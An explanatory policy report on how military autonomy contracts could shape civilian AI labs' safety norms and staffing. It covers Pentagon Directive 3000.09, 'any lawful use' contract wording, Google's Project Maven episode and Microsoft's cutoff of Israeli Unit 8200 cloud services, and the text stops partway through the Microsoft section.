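# How military autonomy programs affect safety norms and talent at civilian AI labs

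## Military autonomy, AI labs and the ways a contract can change a lab

Military autonomy programs aim to have machines do part of the sensing, deciding or acting in war, from sorting drone footage to steering swarms of drones. Since 2017 the US military and its allies have bought, funded and tested AI for such programs from companies whose main business is civilian. Some suppliers are large technology companies such as Google and Microsoft. Others are frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models: Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google DeepMind (Gemini) and xAI (Grok). The American customer is the Department of Defense, or Pentagon, which since September 2025 has also called itself the Department of War.

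A lab's safety norms are the rules and habits, written or unwritten, that govern what it builds, tests, releases or refuses. Military work could weaken these norms if the customer wants fewer limits, the lab wants the customer, and the employees who object most leave. It could also strengthen them if the customer, because it has real enemies, tests harder and guards its secrets better than any civilian client, and the lab adopts those practices. Which of these happens at a given lab depends on what its models do for the military and how much say the lab keeps over them.

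In July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The labs were to develop "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a series of steps on its own, for various military missions.

### From paperwork to weapons

Much military AI is office software. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform built on Google's Gemini, for tasks such as writing documents and doing research (Arroyo, 2025, *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform*). Decision-support software, which advises a person who then decides, is a step closer to combat. A House subcommittee wants controls on such systems, and listed operational planning, target development, "weaponeering" (matching a munition to a target) and engagement recommendation among their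 uses, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

The Pentagon classifies the weapons themselves by the human's role, not by how sophisticated the software is. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. A missile that homes in on a ship after launch is semi-autonomous because a person picked the ship. An operator-supervised weapon selects its own targets while someone watches and can stop it. A fully autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives the common nicknames for the three: human in the loop, on the loop and out of the loop.

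These categories are less distinct than their nicknames suggest. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says that different groups define "autonomous weapons" differently and routinely mix up the narrower classes. It warns that this confusion can lead to dangerous oversights when the military deploys a weapon.

The military uses general-purpose models mainly for paperwork and decision support. As of spring 2026, no public evidence showed the Pentagon using Claude or any other frontier model inside an autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. One practical reason is that a drone closing on a target needs small, fast software on board, while a frontier model normally runs in a data center. But a model that proposes targets strongly influences who gets hit,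 even if a person fires the weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for treating the whole "kill chain" (the software that fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike) as a weapon system in its own right. On that view, some labs may be closer to the weapons business than the usual categories imply.

Military demand for autonomous weapons is growing. The Pentagon plans an Autonomous Warfare Command that would put its scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters, with an initial capability due by October 1, 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

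### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and whose latest public version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Its central requirement is that designers leave commanders and operators room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The word "appropriate" is deliberately loose. According to a 2018 US government paper cited by the Congressional Research Service, the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of a single weapon. Commanders can exercise this judgment without manually controlling a weapon, by deciding how, when, where and why to use it, even if it then finds its own targets.

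Autonomous weapons also need senior approval both before formal development and before fielding. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve development. For fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The reviewers check, among other things, that lawyers have reviewed the weapon and that it will finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or request more input. Several classes are exempt: semi-autonomous weapons, supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles by attacking equipment and not people, and certain kinds of non-lethal weapons. The deputy secretary can waive the review for "urgent military need", though a recent law requires the Pentagon to tell Congress of any waiver.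 The 2023 revision added a flowchart and a working group to guide officials through the process, but no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons, according to Breaking Defense.

The testing requirement also covers semi-autonomous weapons. The military must test hardware and software under realistic conditions, against an adversary who adapts, and test again after later changes to confirm that critical safety features still work. A frontier model's maker may replace it several times a year, so the military would have to test almost continuously. The goal is to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission, which is a less strict standard than minimizing risk.

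The directive does not forbid fully autonomous weapons, and the Congressional Research Service notes that news reports saying it does are wrong. The directive also does not cover cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms or any system that is not a weapon, so a model that summarizes intelligence or drafts a plan can fall outside it.

The directive's text may not last. In June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and called for yearly reviews afterwards. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, worried that a rapid rewrite could reduce testing and human judgment. The deadline passed in early September. The government had published no new version by late that month, according to 谭 (2026), *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a report for the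 Chinese news agency Xinhua that draws on the Washington Post. The same report describes American and Russian diplomats at UN talks in Geneva striking out draft provisions much like those of the 2023 directive, including human review of AI-chosen targets before a strike. This only hints at the direction of the rewrite. By contrast, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes some senators' support for a draft defense bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, where the Pentagon could not revise it alone.

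### Where a supplier can set limits

The directive binds the military. A lab that wants its own limits can set them in several places, and where it sets them affects how they fail.

A lab's most visible safety norm is its usage policy, the published rules on what customers may do with its models. Some labs include red lines, which are uses they will not permit for any customer. A usage policy is easy to write and change, and it binds the government only if the contract incorporates it. A contract clause is more durable because neither side can drop it alone, but its value depends on whether the supplier can detect a breach and is willing to act on it.

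A lab can also build limits into the product. It can train the model to decline certain requests and add filters, which are separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs. These limits work even when nobody is monitoring how the model is used. But they are imprecise, because a request to rank a list of buildings looks much the same whether it is for disaster relief or a bombing raid.

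Monitoring means examining records of use for patterns that no single request would reveal. Labs do this routinely on their own servers, but they may be unable to see anything on a classified network, a government computer network for secret material. One remedy is to place lab employees with security clearances beside the military users. These employees can spot misuse and advise against it, but secrecy rules limit what they may tell colleagues at the lab, including those who decide whether to keep the contract.

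The layers depend on each other because a lab cannot check compliance with a contract clause without monitoring, and cannot act on what it learns without the right to suspend service. The June 2026 order targets the right to suspend. Under the White House text, agencies must make sure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* takes this to mean that a lab could not withdraw a deployed model on its own, even if it had safety concerns. It is less clear how the order applies to refusals that the lab trained into the model before delivery. They are part of the product the government accepted, but an official who needs an answer and gets a refusal might well call that preventing use.

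### "Any lawful use"

In a strategy memo of January 2026, quoted in R Street's *Tech leader*, Hegseth had already called for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". The memo gave an under secretary 180 days to put the words "any lawful use" into any contract for AI services. This wording lets the government use a model for whatever the law allows, without further limits set by the supplier. As Defense One (2026) explained, AI then has to meet only the legal standard that applies to military force in general, not a higher one.

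The case for the "all lawful use" wording is partly that an elected government, unlike a software vendor, answers for how it fights. A military also cannot easily plan if a supplier can veto how it uses a product. Platformer's *The authoritarian AI crisis has arrived* quotes an official telling CNN that legality is the Pentagon's responsibility "as the end user". The columnist, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, responds that there are essentially no federal laws on military AI, so the wording permits almost anything.

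The columnist's claim is too broad, since the law of war and the Constitution still apply and Congress has passed several reporting requirements. But it is close to right about autonomous weapons. No law prohibits the Pentagon from using them in war, as Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out in a letter to Hegseth. The main barrier to using a model in a fully autonomous weapon is therefore Directive 3000.09, a policy that the Pentagon wrote and can rewrite. A lab that signs a contract allowing any lawful use accepts that its limits will change when the Pentagon's do. Anthropic refused to sign, and the Pentagon responded by designating it a supply chain risk. This designation is a legal finding that a supplier's product endangers national security, and it bars the product from certain defense systems.

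### How the work could change a lab

Public figures suggest that the money from military contracts has a modest influence on frontier labs. A contract with a $200 million ceiling may pay less than that, and these labs spend billions of dollars a year on computing. But a lab can also come to depend on a contract through teams that exist only because of it, or through civilian clients who take military approval as a mark of quality.

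Government leverage looks stronger to me than revenue would suggest.

The White House order directs agencies to end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against its policies, even if those companies are only subcontractors. Exceptions can last no more than a year at a time. A lab that holds to a red line can therefore lose subcontracts as well as direct contracts with the Pentagon, and its partners have a reason to urge it to give way.

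The work may also call for special model versions. Soldiers have ordinary reasons to ask questions that a public chatbot refuses, such as how an explosive behaves or where an air defense system is weak, and a lab can train a version that answers them. If the lab keeps that version separate, the norm for everyone else may survive intact, and the lab may even learn to make its refusals more precise. But the exception could spread, because the lab now has the tools for removing refusals and a staff used to removing them.

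Secrecy makes all of this harder to correct, because employees cannot object to uses they do not know about and researchers elsewhere cannot learn from failures that stay classified. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for its classified networks. Two months later, Warren complained that the Pentagon had disclosed almost nothing about the terms beyond "lawful operational use".

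A military contract is most likely to improve a lab's safety norms through stricter testing, but it could as easily teach the lab to rush. A lab whose model had to pass the tests in Directive 3000.09 would face adversarial trials that few civilian customers ask for, though it is unclear whether the Pentagon tests that way in practice. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, of ten officials on ten military AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's own responsible-AI tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The office that teaches those tenets had filled three of its ten posts. The sample was small, at ten of more than 300 projects,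 and some of the projects were at an early stage. But Pentagon leaders are also pushing for speed. The January strategy created a board that can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows AI delivery, according to GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*, and Hegseth has said that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment".

The case for better security is simpler. A thief who copies a model can strip out its safeguards, so preventing theft is a safety norm too. The White House order offers willing companies shared threat intelligence, joint red-team exercises (in which friendly attackers look for weaknesses), help with vetting staff and stronger protection for data centers. Labs could use this help whatever they think of autonomous weapons.

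Vetting also affects who works at a lab. US security clearances go almost entirely to citizens, and many AI researchers are not citizens, so a narrower group does the classified work. People who object to the work may leave or never apply, and people drawn to it may replace them. Over some years, these changes in staff could change a lab's norms without anyone deciding to change them.

### Signs that outsiders can check

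None of these pathways is directly visible, and labs also loosen their rules because competitors have. A change is stronger evidence of a contract's influence if it came soon after the contract, or if labs without such a contract did not make it. Outsiders can look for such changes in five places.

Written rules are the easiest to check, since old versions of a usage policy usually remain online. A deleted prohibition is a clear sign that a lab's safety norms have weakened, but an unchanged one is weaker evidence that they have held, because a private contract may override it.

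Model behavior is harder to fake than a written policy. If a lab's public models begin to help with requests they used to refuse, or a military version refuses much less, the norm has shifted regardless of the policy. But outsiders mostly have to rely on leaks and official statements to learn how models behave on classified networks.

A lab's power to veto or monitor depends on whether it can see how the military uses its model, whether it can suspend service, and whether it has ever done either against the customer's wishes.

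A lab's testing effort shows in how many people and how much time it devotes to evaluation, and in whether a bad result has ever delayed a delivery. Published test results help, but a lab can publish many of them even if no result has ever changed its plans.

Changes in who stays at a lab are the slowest sign of a contract's effect and the easiest to misread. A resignation is stronger evidence when the person gives military work as the reason, and weaker when rivals were offering far better pay. Headcount alone is little help, because a lab can lose every employee who objected and still grow.

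## Google and Project Maven, 2017 to 2019

Project Maven was the Pentagon's first major attempt to put commercial AI to military use, and Google's part in it set off a staff protest that employees at other companies later copied. Google employees found out about the contract, which management had kept quiet, and signed an open letter against it. A few resigned. In 2018, Google said it would not renew the contract.

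### A program to watch drone video

American drones over Iraq and Syria recorded far more video than analysts could watch. In April 2017 Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work set up a team to automate part of the analysis for the campaign against the Islamic State. His memo, *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (Department of Defense, 2017), called for software that would detect objects in the video, classify them and alert an analyst.

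To build such software, people mark each truck or building in old footage by hand, and a neural network trains on the marked images until it can find similar objects in new footage. Maven began with 38 classes of objects, according to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End*. Marine Colonel Drew Cukor, who ran the project, hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work. He also said that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon".

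That was accurate for the early system. Sources told the Center for Public Integrity, an investigative news organization, that the algorithms did not select targets or order strikes, but they helped analysts narrow their focus on potential targets. Maven was therefore decision support and not a weapon, but the video it sorted came from a bombing campaign. Work also planned in his memo to extend the technology to other areas of military intelligence once the first versions succeeded, so a supplier that agreed to label video was joining a program that was meant to expand.

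Google joined Project Maven in September 2017 as a subcontractor to ECS Federal, a Virginia company, for 18 months. *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*, by Conger and Cameron, broke the story in Gizmodo in March 2018. In Google's first public account of the work, a spokesperson told Gizmodo that the company was providing interfaces to TensorFlow, its free machine learning toolkit, to recognize objects in unclassified images, and that the technology was "for non-offensive uses only".

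The contract would hardly have mattered if Google had supplied only TensorFlow, which anyone can download. The digital-rights group EFF inferred from the employees' letter that Google was also providing engineers and expertise to the Pentagon. Leaked documents in The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) support this. An internal timeline describes Google engineers continually refining the product with the military, including its user interface, and visiting an Air Force base to meet the analysts who would use it. Fifty people on the Google team met Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who directed Maven.

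Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told employees that the contract was worth "only" $9 million. In the leaked emails, Aileen Black, of Google's defense sales team, put Google's share at $15 million over 18 months and expected spending to reach $250 million a year. The Intercept interpreted the $250 million as Google's future revenue, but it may have been the budget for the whole program, since the Office of the Secretary of Defense (2020) later requested $250.1 million for all of Maven in fiscal 2021.

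Google's sales team wanted a larger deal than Maven. Black tied Maven to the Pentagon's planned move to cloud computing, whose centerpiece was JEDI, a contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Because of Maven, the Pentagon was also speeding up Google's security certification, which Black called "priceless".

### From a message board to a petition

Fei-Fei Li, then the head scientist at Google Cloud, worried in the same emails that the press would write that Google was secretly building AI weapons. Black expected the news to leak and suggested that Google announce the contract on its own terms, but Google never did. According to Bloomberg's *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018), most employees outside the cloud division did not know about the contract until February 2018, five months after Google signed it. They found out when questions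 began to spread on internal message boards.

Early that year, nine engineers in the cloud division had also refused to build an "air gap", a feature that physically separates one customer's computers from everyone else's. Google needed it to compete for sensitive military contracts, and the engineers did not want to help the government wage war. One person told Bloomberg that Urs Hölzle, Google's top technical executive, agreed to postpone the feature. Another said only that the group got its scope reduced. Colleagues called the engineers the "Group of Nine", and current and former employees described their boycott as a catalyst for the larger protest.

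In April, employees wrote in an open letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war" (IT-Online, 2018). They asked Google to cancel Maven and to "draft, publicize and enforce" a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. The New York Times reported more than 3,100 signatures that month, Gizmodo (2018) nearly 4,000 in May, and Firstpost more than 4,600 by the start of June. Over 700 academics signed a separate letter with similar demands.

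About a dozen employees had resigned by May, and at least 13 by June. Their resignations are unusually good evidence that a military contract led staff to leave, because many of them wrote down their reasons in an internal document that sources described to Gizmodo. Some thought that people rather than algorithms should do work that might end in a killing, or that Google should do no military work at all. Others were angrier at their managers, who they felt had become secretive and stopped listening. Besides Maven, some objected to Google's sponsorship of a conservative political conference and its handling of diversity. One said they could no longer in good faith recommend that anyone join Google.

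Management at first defended the contract. Greene hosted debates with speakers on both sides, and a spokesperson said the software only flagged images for human review and was intended to save lives. Managers had promised an ethics policy within weeks, but it did not appear.

On June 1, 2018, Greene told the cloud division that Google would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019. Greene explained that the backlash had been terrible for the company, according to the Gizmodo report quoted in Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018). This explanation concerned Google's reputation and left open whether the work itself was wrong. The Intercept (2018) reported the same day that Google had not promised to refuse other military AI contracts.

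### The AI Principles and the weapons pledge

Google published its AI Principles on June 7. Most of the text set out broad aims, such as avoiding unfair bias and testing for safety, but it ended with four kinds of application that Google would not design or deploy. Google ruled out weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly help injure them. It also ruled out technologies that gather or use information for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", technologies likely to cause overall harm, and technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

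The employees had asked for much more. In the same document, Google promised to keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. The surveillance ban depended on norms that Google did not spell out. The weapons ban depended on a technology's "principal purpose" and probably would not have excluded Maven, because the principal purpose of software that labels trucks in a video is arguably to save an analyst's time. Google would decide such cases through internal reviews and could change the rules. The PDF version, Google's *AI Principles*, warns that the list of banned applications "may evolve".

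A second commitment, from AI researchers and organizations in many countries, followed in July. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published a pledge not to develop, make, trade or use lethal autonomous weapons, and not to support anyone who did. More than 160 organizations and 2,400 individuals had signed by July 18, according to *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge* (Conn, 2018). Google DeepMind signed as an organization. Its three co-founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, also signed, The Next Web (2018) reported. Australian Defence Magazine lists Jeff Dean, then head of research at Google's AI division, as a signer. Elon Musk, whose company xAI now supplies the Pentagon, signed as well.

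The pledge covered weapons that identify, target and kill a person without a human making the final decision. Conn notes that this leaves out drones under human control and autonomous systems that only defend against other weapons. DeepMind could therefore have signed the pledge and worked on Maven without breaking it. The pledge also had no way to check on signers or penalize them. It had force mainly because prominent people had signed a specific promise that others could later quote back to them.

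### Why the staff had leverage

The petition's four thousand signatures came to roughly 5% of Google's full-time employees. Bloomberg pointed out that the air gap was not technically difficult to build, so Google could easily have assigned other engineers to it.

The Pentagon had come to Google for its people. Shanahan later said that the Pentagon did not want to "reinvent the wheel" and that Google had the best minds in machine learning, according to Roll Call's *Google looks past Project Maven to work anew with the Pentagon* (2019). Such people could find another job within days. Thirteen resignations did no harm to a company of Google's size, but they were a warning that it might lose more of these people or fail to hire them.

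Leaving Maven also cost Google little money. The contract was worth $15 million over 18 months, a negligible sum for a company whose parent took in more than $100 billion a year. The JEDI cloud contract was worth far more, but Google had not won it and lacked security certifications that Amazon and Microsoft already held. The government did not punish Google for leaving Maven, and other Pentagon agencies continued to work with the company.

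Press attention made it harder for Google to hold out against its employees. The company presented itself to the public and to recruits as one that did good, and each new leak made its earlier statements look evasive. Greene admitted in a staff email on June 8 that the $9 million figure had been wrong. She wrote that she had not corrected it sooner because the correction would have leaked and started another "press cycle". Employees could organize quickly because Google had long encouraged open argument on its internal forums. Much of this employee leverage has since weakened.

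### The Pentagon's complaint

Defense officials thought that the protesters had misunderstood the program and that Google had behaved irresponsibly. At the 2019 gathering that Roll Call covered, Shanahan said that the Pentagon had been "very pleased" with Google's work and that critics had wrongly labeled Maven a weapons program. "We lost the narrative very quickly," he said. Secrecy about Google's role had made that more likely, because employees heard about Maven from worried colleagues before anyone who could explain it.

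Work, who had left the government by then, said that the withdrawal could put Americans at risk. He also accused Google of a double standard because its employees were protesting against helping their own military while the company developed AI in China, where the army can use whatever commercial firms create. General Joseph Dunford, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued in March 2019 that Google's work in China would "help an authoritarian government assert control over its own population" and give the Chinese military access to American technology. The investor Peter Thiel, a co-founder of the data-analysis company Palantir, and Senator Josh Hawley made similar criticisms, according to Defense One's *Google Wants More Work from the Defense Department* (2019).

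Michael Brown, director of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, raised a different objection, in effect that a vocal minority had set policy for everyone else. Fortune (2021) reported him as saying that a well-organized group had "caught flat-footed" Google's management, and that the protesters were outnumbered by the company's own veterans and their families.

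Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, replied in 2019 that the company's business in China was limited to advertising and support for an open-source platform. He said that leaving Maven had been a "discrete" decision and did not reflect any unwillingness to work with the Pentagon. By then, Google had ended Dragonfly, its plan for a search engine that would have let Beijing censor and monitor users.

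The charge of a double standard is somewhat persuasive against Google's executives, who had pursued Dragonfly, but less so against the staff, because Google engineers leaked the project. Brown's comparison shows that the protesters were a minority, but not what the veterans or anyone else at Google thought about Maven. Work's warning about danger to Americans is the weakest of these arguments, because the program suffered so little.

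### Maven after Google

Google kept working on Maven for nine months after Greene's announcement, and then another company took over. In March 2019 The Intercept (2019) obtained an email in which Walker told staff that the new contractor, which he did not name, would run some of the work on ordinary Google Cloud servers. Google's internal ethics review had approved this. The approval was possible because, under the principles, reviewers were to consider whether Google was offering a general-purpose tool or building something custom.

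Maven's budget reached $131 million in March 2018, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Google to Separate from Project Maven*, which correctly predicted that Google's exit would not hold back the development of military autonomy. The 2021 request was nearly twice that. Palantir became the main supplier of the Maven Smart System, the software that users see. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) described a five-year contract to extend the system to thousands of users at five of the military's major commands. By September 2026, more than 100,000 personnel were using it (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon's AI chief said that month that it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). In October, the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands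 (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

Maven's software also changed, and now combines satellite images, radar, intercepted communications and other data on one map and proposes targets for officers to approve or reject. US Central Command said it used Maven to narrow down targets for more than 85 airstrikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024. Shanahan and Cukor were right that Maven was not picking targets when Google left, but employees were right to fear that it was heading that way.

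The protest won a weapons ban that stood for almost seven years and shaped what Google sold, so its supporters can argue that it created a lasting safety norm. In late 2019, Walker was still ruling out direct work on weapons, even as he asked the Pentagon for more business. Fortune also credits employees' lobbying with ending Google's pursuit of JEDI in 2018, though the company's missing certifications would have hurt its bid anyway. But the employees gained no say over later changes to the ban, and *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) recounts that Google dropped it in February 2025.

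Critics argue instead that the protest just handed the work to companies with fewer scruples. Palantir was more willing than Google, and Trajectory Magazine noted at the time that Amazon and Microsoft had not met the same resistance from their staff. But Amazon was already handling some Maven workloads in 2017, before anyone at Google objected, and one later supplier, Anthropic, had red lines of its own. The critics also assume that Google would have restrained Maven if it had stayed. The leaked timeline gives little reason to think so, since Google's team was already considering how to meet the military's requests for "more challenging use-cases".

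The stronger objection to Google's leaving Maven is that it reduced scrutiny of the program. Google's employees could challenge Maven in 2018 because some of their colleagues were building it. After March 2019 they could no longer see the work from inside, and in the following years Maven went from labeling video to proposing targets.

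## Microsoft and the Israeli military's use of its cloud

In September 2025, Microsoft switched off some of the cloud and AI services it sold to Israel's Ministry of Defense. Reporters had found that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's electronic intelligence agency, kept recordings of millions of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft enforced its terms of service against a military that was already using the product, whereas Google had left Project Maven by letting its contract run out. Microsoft was perhaps the first major US technology company to revoke the Israeli army's access to a product since the Gaza war began, according to *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026), an analysis from the Institute for Human Rights and Business.

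### What Unit 8200 stored

Microsoft rents storage, computing power and AI services to customers through its cloud platform, Azure. The Israeli military relied on Azure much more after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023. *Revealed* (Davies and Abraham, 2025) reported, based on leaked files, that Microsoft had made deals worth at least $10 million to give the military thousands of hours of technical support. The Associated Press article *Microsoft says it provided AI to Israeli military for war* (Biesecker, Burke and Mednick, 2025) reported that the military's use of commercial AI products rose nearly 200-fold after the attack. The reporters also found that the military used Azure to transcribe and translate intercepted material, which it could then cross-check with its own targeting systems.

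The Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew outlet Local Call revealed the archive of phone calls in a joint investigation on August 6, 2025. +972's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* draws on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources at Microsoft and in Israeli intelligence. In late 2021 the commander of Unit 8200, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Engineers from both organizations then built a segregated area of Azure for the unit. Before that, the unit could store the calls of tens of thousands of people it considered suspects. With Azure it could store the calls of millions, and the project's stated ambition was "a million calls an hour". Officers could play back and analyze the conversations of people who were not suspects when the calls took place.

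By July 2025 the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes of data on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands, equal to about 200 million hours of audio. The documents did not show how much of this belonged to Unit 8200. A later Guardian report, republished by the Irish Examiner as *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, put the archive of calls at up to 8,000 terabytes.

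Three Israeli intelligence sources told the reporters that the unit's archive had helped to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza and was often used as a basis for arrests in the West Bank. One officer said it was where they found an excuse when they had no good reason to arrest someone. Several sources also said it had saved Israeli lives by revealing attacks in advance. All of the sources were anonymous, and Microsoft could not settle either claim in its reviews because it never opened the archive.

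Microsoft said that it had not known about the surveillance, that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity, and that Nadella had attended the 2021 meeting for only ten minutes. The Israeli military denied that Microsoft had ever worked with it on storing or processing data. That denial is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's statement, three months earlier, that it sold the ministry Azure services.

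### Two reviews with different answers

In its earlier statement, Microsoft (2025) reported the results of a first review, which it had begun after complaints from employees and the press. Its staff and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. They found "no evidence" that anyone had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to harm people in Gaza, or that the ministry had broken the terms of service. Microsoft did not name the firm or publish its report, and would not tell Biesecker and colleagues whether the reviewers had consulted the Israeli military.

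Nine days after the August investigation, Microsoft opened a second review and hired the law firm Covington & Burling to run it. On September 25, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith (2025), told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the lawyers had found evidence for "elements" of the Guardian's reporting, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had therefore disabled "specified" subscriptions, including particular storage and AI services, but Smith did not list them. Sources told the Guardian that Microsoft had informed Israeli officials that Unit 8200 had violated its terms. Publicly, Smith wrote that Microsoft does not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians, but he did not say outright that the unit had used Azure for it.

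The second review had a much more precise allegation to check, but the first also seems to have failed because employees held back information. IHRB wrote bluntly that "those who knew most told the least". *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry* (Davies and Abraham, 2026) reports that senior people at Microsoft came to worry that some staff at the Israeli subsidiary had not been fully open with headquarters. Its sources said the inquiry had looked at employees who felt torn between the company and their support for the military after October 7.

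### What Microsoft could see

Microsoft cannot see software that customers run on their own machines. It also could not see into the ministry's government cloud, which other companies supply. Google, for example, serves the Israeli government under a contract called Project Nimbus. Microsoft chose not to look at the content on Azure because it promises all customers privacy. The investigators worked only from Microsoft's own records, such as financial statements, internal documents, emails and chat messages.

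Records like these can show how much storage a customer rents, in which country, and which AI services it pays for, but not whether a file is a payroll database or a recording of someone's phone call. For that, Microsoft depended on what its employees knew, and some of its engineers had been in daily contact with the unit. An intelligence source told +972 Magazine that nobody was supposed to tell executives at the Israeli subsidiary exactly what the data was, but "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out". The unit had said that it was running out of space for audio files.

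Some of the Microsoft employees who worked with Unit 8200 were its veterans or reservists, yet headquarters apparently did not find out about the misuse. An AI lab that cannot see into a classified network may rely on its own cleared employees to notice misuse. Secrecy rules and loyalty may each partly explain why Microsoft's headquarters did not find out, and both could affect a lab's cleared staff.

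Microsoft could nevertheless act on incomplete evidence because it ran the servers. It could disable a subscription without opening a file or entering an Israeli base, and the ministry's standard commercial contract bound it to Microsoft's terms. The secrecy of the data was no obstacle, since the unit had planned to move up to 70% of its data to Azure, including top secret material. On a classified network, the government may control the machines, so the supplier may have no usage records and no way to turn anything off. The White House order of June 2026 also aims to stop suppliers to American agencies from disabling AI that troops depend on. Leaks from a classified network are also less likely because passing on a classified document is a crime, whereas the Guardian's documents were a company's internal papers.

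### The staff campaign

Microsoft employees who were upset about Gaza first petitioned the company to call for a ceasefire. During 2024 they began to focus on Microsoft's own contracts, according to *Microsoft faces growing unrest over role in Israel's war on Gaza*, a Guardian report reposted by AURDIP. By the middle of that year, some had formed No Azure for Apartheid, which asked Microsoft to cancel its cloud and AI contracts with the Israeli military and disclose its ties to the Israeli government.

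The group's tactics became steadily more disruptive. In October 2024 Microsoft fired two employees over an unauthorized vigil at its headquarters. In February 2025 it ejected five from a meeting with Nadella. In April two more interrupted the company's 50th anniversary event, and one of them shouted at its head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, that Microsoft "powers this genocide". The group told the Associated Press that the company fired both (O'Brien, 2025, *Microsoft workers say they've been fired after 50th anniversary protest*). In August protesters camped on the headquarters campus and then livestreamed a sit-in at Smith's office, according to LeadDev. Police arrested seven people, two of whom worked at Microsoft. The company fired those two and then two others who had joined protests on its premises, according to *Microsoft fires 4 workers for on-site protests over company's ties to Israel*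 in The Times of Israel. Microsoft cited serious breaches of company policy and "significant safety concerns", according to Dawn.

In total, Microsoft dismissed at least eight employees in under a year. Google's managers held debates with the Maven protesters in 2018, but in 2024 Google too fired dozens of employees over sit-ins against Nimbus.

The campaign was also smaller than the one against Maven. Arab News' *Fired employees accuse Microsoft of complicity in Gaza genocide* (2025) reported more than 2,000 employee signatures by late August, about 1% of Microsoft's workforce. An organizer said in ScheerPost's *Meet the fired Microsoft employees challenging the company's complicity* (2025) that dozens of workers had told the group they wanted to quit, but this does not show how many did. A technician in Italy resigned in mid-2026 over Microsoft's support for Unit 8200 and urged colleagues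 to use their power as the people who build the company's technology (ynet's *הצטרפו לאינתיפאדת עובדים. מיקרוסופט מזינה רצח עם בפלסטין* (2026)). There is little sign that Microsoft lost people it could not replace.

### Staff, press or contract

Campaigners say their pressure led to Microsoft's cut in services to the Israeli military. Progressive International's *How Microsoft Workers Helped Halt a Major Contract With the Israeli Military* (2025) calls the cut "a direct concession" to the employees' petitions, disruptions and sit-ins. IHRB instead credits outside journalism and the legal review that followed.

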